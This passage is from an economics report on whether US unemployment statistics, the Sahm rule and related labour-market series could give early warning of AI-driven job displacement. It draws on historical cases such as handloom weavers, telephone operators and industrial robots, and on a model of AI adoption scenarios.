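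The employment-population ratio for ages 25 to 54 avoids most of these problems. It leaves out most students and retired people, and it falls whenever someone in the age group stops working, whatever they do next. The ratio was 80.7 percent in November, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026). If 1.3 million of the roughly 130 million people in this age group lost their jobs and immediately stopped looking, the ratio would fall by one percentage point, whereas U-3 would rise by only about 0.03 percentage points.

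The ratio doesn't show why people aren't working, so more parents staying at home would look the same as more people losing jobs to AI. Like U-3, it misses cuts in hours. Its age range excludes not only students but also 22-year-old graduates, whom a hiring freeze would probably affect first.

### Hiring and job-finding

The job-finding rate should react earlier than any of these, because it falls as soon as jobs get harder to find. Statisticians can calculate it from the household survey by matching a person's answers from one month to the next. This is possible because interviewers contact the same household for four months, stop for eight, and return for another four.

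But the matching magnifies mistakes. If an interviewer wrongly records someone as unemployed in March and gets it right in April, the data show her finding a job that she had all along. Small groups are also hard to track. Anthropic measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI, meaning those where people already use it for many of the tasks. The average since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent below the 2022 level, and even with several years of data the drop was barely statistically significant. (This is not quite the job-finding rate, since it includes people who move from one job to another.)

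Berger shows that the length of unemployment can be a misleading substitute. The median rose to 12.2 weeks in November 2026, a five-year high, because the number of people unemployed for less than 15 weeks had fallen over the year. The number unemployed for 15 weeks or more had barely changed, so the rise wasn't evidence that jobs were getting harder to find.

Employers also report hiring directly through the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which collects the number of vacancies and hires from about 21,000 workplaces each month. The results normally come out about a month after the unemployment rate for the same period. They are broken down by industry but not by occupation or age, so they can't show hiring of junior programmers separately from other hiring at software companies. Hires are probably a better series to watch than vacancies, because posting a vacancy costs little and,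 as Anthropic notes, fewer openings in one exposed role may be offset by more in a related one.

### Graduates and particular occupations

The monthly jobs report has no unemployment rate for recent graduates. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates one from the household survey behind that report, but updates it only quarterly. The closest monthly figure is the rate for everyone aged 20 to 24, which includes many people without degrees. That rate went from 7.1 percent in August 2026 to 8.0 in September and 7.5 in October. Among women of that age, it fell from 8.0 to 6.8 percent in one month. Nothing in the economy plausibly explains swings like these, so anyone designing a warning indicator would need to average several months.

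Unemployment by last occupation should rise first in the jobs that AI does best, but the sample for a single occupation can be very small. According to BLS's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026), each respondent now represents about 3,500 people. In an occupation with 500,000 people and 4 percent unemployment, the estimate would be based on about six unemployed respondents, and two more would raise the rate to 5.4 percent.

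The published monthly table uses broad occupational groups, such as office and administrative support, and none of them includes people who have never had a job. Researchers can learn more by pooling occupations by their exposure to AI. Anthropic estimates that its version of this method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to workers with no exposure.

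An occupation's unemployment rate is also a safer signal than its share of the unemployed. Ma (2025), in *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers*, reported a JPMorgan finding that knowledge workers made up a larger share of the unemployed than manual service workers for the first time, which JPMorgan's economist called "ominous". But knowledge workers had grown from 30 to nearly 45 percent of all employment since the early 1980s, so their share of the unemployed would have grown even if their jobs were as secure as ever. In October 2026, the unemployment rate was 2.1 percent in management and professional occupations and 5.5 percent in service occupations.

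### How far to trust the numbers

The household survey is timely but imprecise. The October 2026 figures came out on November 6, about three weeks after the week they described. But according to BLS's *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*, a monthly change in the rate has to be at least 0.21 points to be statistically significant at the 90 percent level. Only two monthly changes from January 2024 to March 2026 were that large, and chance alone would produce about that many. The fall from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November 2026 was 0.11 points before rounding, so unemployment may not have actually fallen that month.

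The survey has become less precise. Its sample of 60,000 eligible households is the same size as in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61 percent. The share of households that respond has fallen from the low 90s to the upper 60s over about 15 years. BLS calculates that a net change of fewer than 50 responses can now move the headline unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

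Low response may also bias the unemployment rate. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) cites research showing that people who were unemployed or outside the labour force were more likely to be missing from later interviews. If the survey loses unemployed people faster than employed ones, it will understate unemployment, and an alarm based on it will go off late. BLS's *CPS Response Rates* says the agency's estimates have stayed reliable, but accepts that a continued decline in response rates would gradually make them less able to detect change.

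The government shutdown in autumn 2025 left October without data and also disrupted the November survey. The Census Bureau, which runs the interviews, sent no advance letters before that survey, and the response rate dropped to 64 percent, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. By February 2026 the overall rate was back on its earlier downward trend. But Miller and Pitts found that households recruited since the shutdown were still responding less than expected, and that the overall rate hid this because households recruited earlier were unusually cooperative. The last of those earlier households leave the sample by January 2027.

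BLS also adopts new population estimates each January without correcting the earlier months. This creates a break in the series, so comparisons of numbers of people across a January can be badly wrong. Berger points to an experimental BLS series that removes the break, and it shows the labour force growing by 337,000 over the past year, rather than losing a million people as Rainey reported. The same break distorts the apparent fall of 120,000 in the number of people with jobs. People leaving the labour force therefore explain less of the low unemployment of late 2026 than the published figures suggest.

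New population estimates can change percentages too. The participation rate fell by 0.62 percentage points in the year to March 2026, but 0.4 points of that came from the new estimates, and the rest was too small to be significant.

BLS rarely revises the unemployment rate after publishing it, apart from a yearly update to the seasonal adjustment. It revises the payroll count, which comes from a separate survey of employers, much more. BLS first put job growth for September 2026 at 29,000, then raised it to 60,000 and then cut it to 3,000. A warning based on payrolls could be issued and then withdrawn a month later.

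BLS also wants to let people answer its household survey online, but it warns that they may answer questions about job searching differently without an interviewer. It proposes running the old and new surveys side by side for about 18 months. Without that overlap, it would be hard to tell whether a jump in unemployment came from the economy or from the change in survey method.

### Levels, changes and the Sahm rule

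An alarm can respond to how high unemployment is or to how fast it has risen. The best-known example of the second kind is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm designed so that the government could send out stimulus payments automatically at the start of a recession. The formula is

Sahm reading = average rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months.

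The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous year. In May, June and July 2024, unemployment was 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, an average of 4.13 percent. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60 percent, so the difference was 0.53 points, which matches the reading in Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*.

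No recession followed. According to DatasetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*, the rule had a flawless record until then. A likely reason is that the labour force was growing quickly, partly through immigration, so unemployment rose without mass layoffs. Sahm had always been careful about this, describing the rule as "an empirical regularity" and "not a law of nature". By June 2026 the reading had fallen to 0.07.

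Measuring changes in the unemployment rate avoids the need to decide what rate is normal. The rate was above 5 percent in every quarter from the start of 1994 to early 1997, so an alarm set at that level would have sounded for more than three years while the labour market was improving.

The disadvantage is that a slow rise can escape notice. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points every month, the Sahm reading would settle at 12 × 0.04 = 0.48, just below the 0.5-point threshold, and never give a signal. Over five years, unemployment would rise from 4.0 to 6.4 percent. The rule could realistically fail this way if AI spreads through the economy as gradually as some economists expect. An indicator for AI should therefore use both the level of unemployment and its change.

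### Which series to choose

| Series | Delay | Noise | When AI displacement would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline rate (U-3) | 3 weeks | 0.21-point monthly change needed | Soon after layoffs; late in a hiring freeze |
| U-6 | 3 weeks | Rose 0.3 points in October 2026, largely on part-time work | Slightly earlier, if hours fall first |
| Participation | 3 weeks | 0.36-point yearly change needed; January breaks | Late |
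| Employment ratio, ages 25–54 | 3 weeks | Roughly 0.3 points a month | Soon after layoffs, even if people stop looking |
| Job-finding rate | 3 weeks or more | High for small groups | Early |
| Hires and openings | 5 weeks or more | Small sample; no detail by occupation | Early |
| Recent graduates | Quarterly; 3 weeks for ages 20–24 | Ages 20–24 moved 0.9 points in a month | Early, unless they return to study |
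| Last occupation | 3 weeks | Very high for single occupations | Early for layoffs; misses new entrants |

The delays for the household series are measured from the survey week, and the delay for hires and openings from the end of the month. The 0.3-point figure for the employment ratio is a rough calculation from the error BLS gives for total employment.

The headline unemployment rate is worth keeping, as a three-month average. It is published quickly, BLS rarely revises it, and the public already understands it. The employment-population ratio for ages 25 to 54 should go beside it, because the headline rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If the ratio falls while unemployment stays flat, there is a problem that the headline rate doesn't show.

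A third series should cover the young people whom the other two mostly miss. The best candidate is the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in highly exposed occupations, compared with the rate in unexposed ones. This series is too noisy to trigger a policy by itself, but a drop lasting a year or more would be a good reason to investigate. The rules for all three series should state in advance what happens when a month's data are missing.

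## What unemployment did in past technological shifts and slumps

The designer of a warning system also needs to know how the chosen data series behave without transformative AI. Machines have eliminated whole occupations and hurt some towns for decades, but the national unemployment rate has usually changed little. Rates of 25 percent and above have had other causes, mostly financial crises.

### The handloom weavers

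Britain's handloom weavers are the standard example of workers ruined by a machine, although earlier spinning machines had made them prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, but only 300 by about 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). People still wove the yarn into cloth by hand, so the number of weavers rose more than sixfold between 1780 and 1820. In the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

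Then the power loom arrived. The table combines pay figures from Acemoglu and Johnson with numbers from Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Share of cloth woven by power | Weekly pay in old pence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 0% | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 10% | 99 |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 55% | 75 (in 1830) |

By 1845 only 60,000 weavers were left, and by 1860 only 10,000. But their pay had already fallen by more than half while their number was still growing. Nobody surveyed unemployment at the time, but most weavers would have counted as employed under today's definitions, since by the 1830s they were reportedly working 14 to 16 hours a day. A warning system based on unemployment might not have triggered until weavers had been poor for more than a decade.

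Power looms can't fully explain the collapse in weavers' pay before 1820, when they wove only a tenth of the cloth. Weaving was easy to learn, and the 56,000 people who joined the trade after 1806 probably helped to push pay down. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the collapse, and the evidence for their explanation is much stronger for the 1820s and 1830s.

Other industries didn't make up for the loss. Real wages across the British economy were roughly flat from the late 1700s to 1820, and probably didn't start rising until the 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson think this was partly because new kinds of work came late, with the railways, and weren't widespread until after 1850. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been in his sixties by then. Most workers also couldn't vote or legally bargain as a group, so they had little power to claim a share of the gains.

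Women who spun at home lost their work even earlier. Acemoglu and Johnson cite historians who thought that weaving quickly absorbed anyone displaced from spinning, whereas Allen calls these job losses the first large-scale technological unemployment. Both could be right about different places, since weaving boomed in Lancashire but that did little to help women in Cotswold villages.

### A century of leaving the farm

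The share of American workers in farming fell from about 41 percent in 1900 to about 2 percent in 2000, as tractors, harvesters and other machines replaced human labour. Unemployment was about 5 percent in 1900, according to later estimates, and 4 percent in 2000.

One reason is that the change was slow. A fall of 39 percentage points over a century is about 0.4 points a year. In today's labour force that would be fewer than 700,000 jobs a year, while roughly 5 million Americans leave or lose a job in an ordinary month. Many farmers also never had to change occupation, because their children took jobs in town instead.

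Some severe job losses do not show up in the national figures. The economist John Cogan traced much of the steep fall in employment among black teenagers between 1950 and 1970 to the disappearance of low-skilled farm work in the South. Machines had taken over the cotton harvest there, and the young people who would have picked cotton did not find enough other work.

### Two earlier scares

Around 1930, the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment". He meant joblessness caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it a temporary phase of maladjustment, but as the Depression got worse, many people concluded that machines had permanently reduced the need for workers.

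The next 15 years were a good test of that idea. American factories kept their machines, yet unemployment fell to about 1 percent in 1944. Conscription explains part of that fall, but the rate was still only 3.8 percent in 1948, after most soldiers had come home. The economy had lacked spending in the 1930s, and the war supplied it.

The same fear returned when unemployment reached 7.1 percent in May 1961. President Kennedy called maintaining full employment during automation the major domestic challenge of the decade. In 1964 a group of academics and activists warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between work and income, and asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. Johnson appointed a commission, which reported in 1966 that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general. It blamed the high unemployment mainly on weak growth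 in demand. Automation had continued, but by then unemployment had fallen below 4 percent, after a large tax cut and rising spending on the Vietnam War.

In both decades, people mistook a shortage of spending for a shortage of work. That doesn't prove the next such warning will be wrong, since the machines of the 1960s could do much less than the people issuing the warnings believed.

### Telephone operators

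In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Most callers couldn't dial a number themselves, so an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years the telephone industry, led by AT&T, introduced mechanical switching in over half of the US network, one city at a time.

Cities switched to dial telephones at different times, which gave Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) an unusually good comparison for *Answering the Call of Automation*. They used complete census records from 1910 to 1940 for 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They measured how young women's employment changed after a city switched, relative to cities that hadn't, and allowed for different trends in larger and smaller cities. They looked at white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 because almost all operators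 came from this group.

The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately. Operating had provided about 2 percent of the group's jobs at any one time. But turnover was high, so the loss may have closed off an entry-level job to as many as 10 to 15 percent of women in some cohorts.

Yet young women who came of age after the switch were about as likely to work. The share of the group with a job, about 40 percent on average, changed by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The standard error on the first figure is 0.43 points, so that result alone is only moderately strong evidence. But Feigenbaum and Gross also found that, among those with jobs, the shares working as secretaries and in restaurants grew by nearly as much as the operators' share shrank.

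Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross matched census records to family trees on a genealogy website so that they could follow women whose surnames changed when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had kept manual switchboards. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Those who still worked were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation.

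The recovery also depended on the economy. Where the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch. A comparison between cities can't detect an effect that spread evenly across the country, though losing 2 percent of young women's jobs would hardly have changed the national unemployment rate.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are a popular example of workers who survived automation. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines helped cut the average urban branch from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened about 43 percent more of them in urban areas, probably helped by looser rules on where they could open. The two changes nearly cancel out (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93), and the national number of tellers rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010.

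By 2023 the number of bank tellers had fallen to roughly 350,000, as customers moved to banking online. Cash machines had taken over one of a teller's tasks, but smartphones removed much of the reason to visit a branch. The 200,000 jobs lost were only about 0.1 percent of the labour force, and the decline took more than a decade.

### Industrial robots

Industrial robots provide the clearest evidence of a technology reducing total employment. These are programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or move things without an operator. Between 1993 and 2007, American industry added about one robot for every thousand workers.

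Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas that approximate local labour markets. They couldn't simply compare places that bought many robots with places that bought few, because a struggling factory might buy robots and cut jobs for the same underlying reason. Instead they calculated each zone's exposure, roughly as

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry in Europe).

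The job shares date from before the recent advances in robotics. The robot figures come from five European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, so they reflect what robots could do by then rather than the troubles of particular American firms.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no exposure. The exposed zones had not been doing any worse between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that an earlier decline explains these results. Detroit's exposure was about nine robots per thousand workers higher than that of West Palm Beach, Florida, which implies a difference of about 4 percentage points in the employment ratio on their main estimate.

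The national effect is smaller, because robots also make goods cheaper for people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo put it at a fall of about 0.2 percentage points in employment and 0.42 percent in wages. These estimates depend on their model of trade between zones, so they are less certain than the local one. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across countries and got more favourable results. They found that robots raised productivity and wages, and reduced employment only among low-skilled workers.

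About three-quarters of the extra people without jobs left the labour force, and only a quarter were unemployed. If the same split applied nationally, robots would have raised the US unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points over 14 years, which is too little for the household survey to detect. Even a 0.2-point fall in the employment-population ratio is easy to miss.

### A test for an automation revolution

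Robots are only a small part of automation. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for a broader change, using 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Hanson's proposal to track automation job by job comes from this research, as does his finding that greater automation barely affected a job's pay or employment. If an automation revolution had begun, average automation should have risen unusually fast, or machines should have started taking over different kinds of work.

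They found neither. The best predictors of automation were ordinary features of a job, such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work. The top 25 features explained over half of the variation in automation between jobs. The best predictors stayed the same throughout the period.

The main weakness is that experts' standards may have changed, as Hanson acknowledged in *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A job that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed only moderately so in 2019, which could hide a large increase in automation. In another post, *No Recent Automation Revolution*, he allowed for effects in narrow categories such as jobs that use robots, so his results don't contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo's. They are harder to reconcile with *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, in which Aaronson and Phelan (2020) studied what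 happens to low-wage jobs when the minimum wage rises. They found that automation had been accelerating since the financial crisis and replacing a wider range of routine work.

Scholl and Hanson found no automation revolution in the period they studied, so their data can't support their conclusion that workers would have little to fear from one. They do provide a useful baseline for two decades in which many people predicted mass automation. Annual unemployment was 4.2 percent in 1999 and 3.7 percent in 2019, and the 10 percent peak in between followed a financial crisis.

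### Why the national rate barely moved

The number of jobs in an industry is its output divided by the output of each worker. If a machine doubles what a worker can produce, the industry needs half as many people unless it sells more. Sometimes lower prices attract enough buyers to make up the difference. Cotton grew from about 1 percent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 percent by 1811–13, which is why machine spinning created so much work for weavers. When food gets cheaper, people don't eat twice as much, but they can spend the savings on other things, and the businesses that make those things can hire.

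Technology can also create new occupations. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) list this, cheaper goods and spending in other industries as the main ways employment can recover. They note that most theories compare the economy before and after a technology arrives and skip the period in between, when people are searching for work or have the wrong skills. The unemployment rate measures joblessness during that period. In *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future*, Graetz (2020) describes these adjustments as costly for individual workers.

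New kinds of work seem to best explain why young women still found jobs after dialling replaced telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Cheaper or faster calls can't explain it, because phone companies typically raised their prices after the switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

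Low pay can also protect jobs. Allen notes that in the 1840s, when British cotton makers had largely abandoned handlooms, Irish linen makers still used them because Irish labour was too cheap for a power loom to be worth buying. After the Famine, the population shrank, wages rose, and linen makers adopted power looms.

Some of these protections could fail with AI. Cheaper goods and higher spending create jobs only if making the extra goods requires workers. The economist David Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all of its work. If AI systems and robots could meet the extra demand by themselves, companies would buy more computers and robots instead of hiring.

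New tasks may be the source of work most vulnerable to AI. A mechanical switch could connect calls but couldn't type, so an operator's daughter could become a typist. If an AI could learn new office work as quickly as a new employee, it could take over each new task as soon as somebody thought of it. Less capable AI would leave more room for new work, but judging by the British experience, people might wait decades for it. Low wages wouldn't protect workers indefinitely either, because wages can fall only so far, as Leicht argued.

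People who lose their jobs and leave the labour force are still out of work, but they are no longer counted as unemployed. This happened to most of the people whom robots put out of work. Nothing about AI would prevent it from happening again, so the unemployment rate could stay fairly low even if everything that used to restore employment had stopped working.

### Where unemployment did reach 25 percent

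Unemployment has reached 25 percent from causes other than new machines. The table gives annual averages for the first three cases, a quarterly figure for South Africa and a monthly one for April 2020.

| Place and date | Peak | Speed of rise | Duration | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1933 | 24.9% | 22 points in 4 years | Above 10% for 10 years | Bank failures, falling prices, collapse in spending |
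| Spain, 2013 | 26.1% | 18 points in 6 years | Above 20% for 5 years | End of a building boom, euro debt crisis, spending cuts |
| Greece, 2013 | 27.5% | 20 points in 5 years | Above 20% for 6 years | Government debt crisis, spending cuts |
| South Africa, late 2021 | 35.3% | About 14 points in 13 years | Almost always above 20% since at least 2008 | Legacy of apartheid, slow growth, pandemic |
| United States, April 2020 | 14.8% | 11 points in 2 months | Above 10% for 4 months | Pandemic closures |

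The 1933 peak comes from the Bureau's standard series, which counts relief workers as unemployed. Joseph Stiglitz and colleagues have argued that rising farm productivity helped cause the Depression, because it cut farmers' incomes while many of them couldn't afford to move to the cities. Most economists put much more weight on the banking collapse and the policies that made it worse. The speed at which unemployment rose supports them, since farm productivity didn't suddenly jump in 1930.

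Spain and Greece are the closest modern equivalents. In Spain, construction companies had employed a large share of young men, and many workers had temporary contracts that employers could easily end. Greece's economy shrank by about a quarter. Neither country had a sudden wave of automation. Spain's unemployment rate had fallen to about 10 percent by 2025, when its employers had far better technology than in 2013.

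South Africa differs from the others because its very high unemployment is long-standing, not a rise from a normal level. Apartheid gave most of the population poor schooling and forced many people to live far from jobs, and growth since then has been too slow to create enough work for them. The rate was still about 32 percent in the third quarter of 2025. An alarm set at 25 percent would have been sounding there for years for reasons unrelated to AI.

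A warning based on the official unemployment rate would have stopped during mass job losses in South Africa. In the second quarter of 2020, the country lost about 2.2 million jobs, but the official rate fell from 30.1 to 23.3 percent because the lockdown had stopped people from looking for work, and the rate leaves out people who aren't looking.

American unemployment rose to its April 2020 peak much faster than in the other cases and fell much sooner. About 18 million of the 23 million unemployed were on temporary layoff. By December 2021 the rate was back below 4 percent. A very steep rise can therefore do less lasting damage than a slow one if employers still want the same workers back.

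### Do recessions speed up automation?

Technological shifts and slumps may overlap, because employers might do much of their automating during recessions. Until the 1980s, American employment usually recovered soon after output did. After the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, it took much longer, a pattern economists call a jobless recovery. The 2001 recession ended that November, but unemployment kept rising until June 2003.

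Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu proposed an explanation for jobless recoveries in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, which circulated from 2012 and appeared in a journal in 2020. They looked at routine jobs, such as clerical work and operating machines, which follow set procedures and are relatively easy to automate. These jobs had been declining for decades, but almost all the losses happened during recessions. They came back after earlier recessions but not after the recent ones. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that this could account for the jobless recoveries in total employment.

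One possible reason is that firing people and reorganising a business are disruptive, so companies put them off while sales are good. When sales fall, they have less to lose. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found some support for this in job advertisements. In the American cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hardest, employers raised their skill requirements more than elsewhere, kept them high after the recovery, and invested more in computers.

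Graetz and Michaels tested whether technology causes jobless recoveries, using data on 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. Output had recovered more slowly after recent recessions, but employment had not. Industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, did not have slower job recoveries. They concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. Since other rich countries had much the same technology, something particular to the United States may explain its jobless recoveries. Another objection to blaming technology is that many routine jobs are in manufacturing, which always shrinks in recessions, so the timing of the losses may be weak evidence that automation caused them.

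The recovery from the 2020 slump also fits the theory badly. The risk of infection gave employers an unusually strong reason to replace people with machines, yet employment recovered quickly. Generous government support kept spending high, which may have mattered more than the incentive to automate.

If Jaimovich and Siu are right about the United States, an AI alarm based on unemployment could stay silent for years while employers learned what AI could do, then go off in the next recession. The recession would look like the obvious cause, and some of the lost jobs would never come back.

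## Working out what AI would do to the rate

No past machine could do most kinds of work, so economists have to use models to estimate what such a machine would do to unemployment. For very capable AI, their models give unemployment rates from about 3 to 27 percent. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about wages and job searching rather than about the AI.

### The arithmetic of 25 percent

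Let s be the monthly separation rate, f the monthly job-finding rate and u the unemployment rate. Each month, s × (1 − u) of the labour force becomes unemployed and f × u finds work. The unemployment rate settles when the two flows are equal, which gives

u = s ÷ (s + f).

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the normal US values at 0.92 percent for s and 23 percent for f, mostly based on the household survey. The formula gives an unemployment rate of 0.92 ÷ 23.92, or about 3.8 percent. The paper's separation rate, s, covers only people who become unemployed when they leave a job, so it is much lower than total turnover, which includes people who go straight to another job.

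The job-finding rate is normally 25 times the separation rate. For unemployment to settle at 25 percent, that ratio would have to fall to 3. The table shows three ways this could happen, assuming the change comes overnight and then lasts.

| What changes | Become unemployed each month (s) | Find a job each month (f) | Average search | Unemployment after one year | Unemployment in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
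| Nothing | 0.92% | 23% | 4 months | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Only job losses rise | 7.7% | 23% | 4 months | 24.7% | 25% |
| Only job-finding falls | 0.92% | 2.8% | 3 years | 11.5% | 25% |
| Both change | 2.8% | 8.3% | 1 year | 19.8% | 25% |

If only job losses rose, and people still found new jobs as quickly as they do today, nearly 13 million Americans would have to become unemployed every month, compared with about 1.5 million now. That combination is hard to imagine, because employers cutting that many jobs would not be hiring at the normal pace.

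Very long job searches are a more plausible result of AI, since it could take over the jobs people would otherwise move to. But unemployment would then rise slowly. Even if the average search lengthened to three years overnight, the rate would be about 16 percent after two years and just under 20 percent after three. An alarm set at 25 percent would therefore go off years after the job market had broken down.

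The warning might never come, because the formula ignores people who stop looking for work. Suppose job searches take three years and another 5 percent of unemployed people permanently stop looking each month. The unemployment rate then settles at about 11 percent instead of 25, while the labour force keeps shrinking.

### From tasks to unemployment

The formula doesn't show how AI would change s and f. Korinek, Jones and their colleagues built a model to work that out, and the Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. It is the most detailed public attempt to turn assumptions about AI into a US unemployment rate.

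The model divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent are in "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office work. The other 38 percent do work such as construction, cleaning, cooking and driving. In the model, AI can do tasks only in the cognitive group. The division is crude, since the cognitive group includes nurses, whose work is partly physical.

Every job is a bundle of tasks, and people perform each task many times. AI may be used for some contract reviews, for example, and not for others. When it is used, it either augments the worker, who then gets through more reviews, or automates the review by doing it alone. The effect on unemployment then follows in four steps:

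1. AI reduces the need for cognitive workers. Automation moves a whole piece of work from a person to a machine. Augmentation has a weaker effect, because cheaper reviews attract more customers, and the model assumes that this extra demand absorbs half of the labour saved. AI may also create new tasks for people.
2. Other occupations need more workers. If architects produce designs faster, for instance, there may be more buildings to construct.
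3. Cognitive pay would have to fall for everyone in the group to keep their jobs, but it falls slowly. Until it has fallen far enough, employers want fewer people than they have. They first stop replacing those who quit, then lay off the rest.
4. Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but searching outside their own group is much less effective. The model sets this effectiveness at 17 percent in normal times, because only about one in seven people who find a job switch groups.

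A simple approximation gives the size of the shift:

growth in other occupations' employment ≈ A × P × (1 − N) + ½ × A × (1 − P) × G.

In the middle scenario, the share of all work done with AI (A) is 12 percent, the fraction of that work AI does alone (P) is 0.75, the number of new human tasks for each automated one (N) is 0.25, and the productivity gain in logarithms (G) is 0.45. Other occupations then need about 7.4 percent more workers. The cognitive group is larger, so it has to shrink by only about 4.5 percent to supply them.

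Unemployment depends on how quickly those people move, so it can rise only slightly even when many workers are displaced. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, gives an example that matches the middle scenario. By 2030, 2.5 percent of all workers have lost their place in cognitive work. Most of them, 1.8 percent of all workers, have already moved to other occupations, and the remaining 0.7 percent still need to.

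### The three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of assumptions, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. They don't say how likely each one is. All three start in mid-2026, when, by their estimate, AI could help with 14 percent of the economy's tasks and people used it for a tenth of that work.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
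|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Resulting share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of searching outside one's own group | 17% | 8% | 4% |
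| Share of missing workers that growing occupations try to hire each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

In the extreme scenario, faster hiring lowers unemployment somewhat, while greater difficulty switching occupations raises it. The results are for the start of 2030.

| Results for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
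| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive pay compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Substantial change would be hard to see in the unemployment rate. The economy would grow faster than in any year of the 1990s dot-com boom, but unemployment would be only 4.6 percent, below the lowest tier of Anthropic's policy framework. The rise of 0.8 points over three and a half years might also be too slow to trigger the Sahm rule.

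The extreme scenario describes a transformed economy. GDP is growing in 2030 at a rate that would double it about every four and a half years. More than a fifth of cognitive jobs have disappeared, and income equal to 15 percent of GDP has moved from workers to the owners of capital. Yet total unemployment is 11.9 percent, less than half of the 25 percent that people often propose as a threshold.

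The national unemployment rate is much lower than the rate among cognitive workers because demand for other workers is strong. Builders and cleaners are in short supply, their pay is a third higher than it would have been without AI, and fewer of them are unemployed than in normal times. If conditions in those occupations stayed the same, roughly 40 percent of cognitive workers would have to be unemployed for the national rate to reach 25 percent.

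The warning also comes late, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The model's adoption curves imply that AI does about 7.5 percent of all work at the start of 2028 in the extreme scenario and about 4 percent in the substantial one. The extreme figure rises to 17 percent by the start of 2029 and 30 percent by the start of 2030. Someone watching unemployment at the end of 2027 would have little idea which scenario the country was in, and two years later the upheaval would already have happened.

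According to Anthropic's guide, the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI. The model takes the gains from self-improvement as given and calculates their effect on the economy. A runaway acceleration of AI research would therefore be one of the causes of the 11.9 percent unemployment rate, so the rate would rise too late to give early warning of the acceleration.

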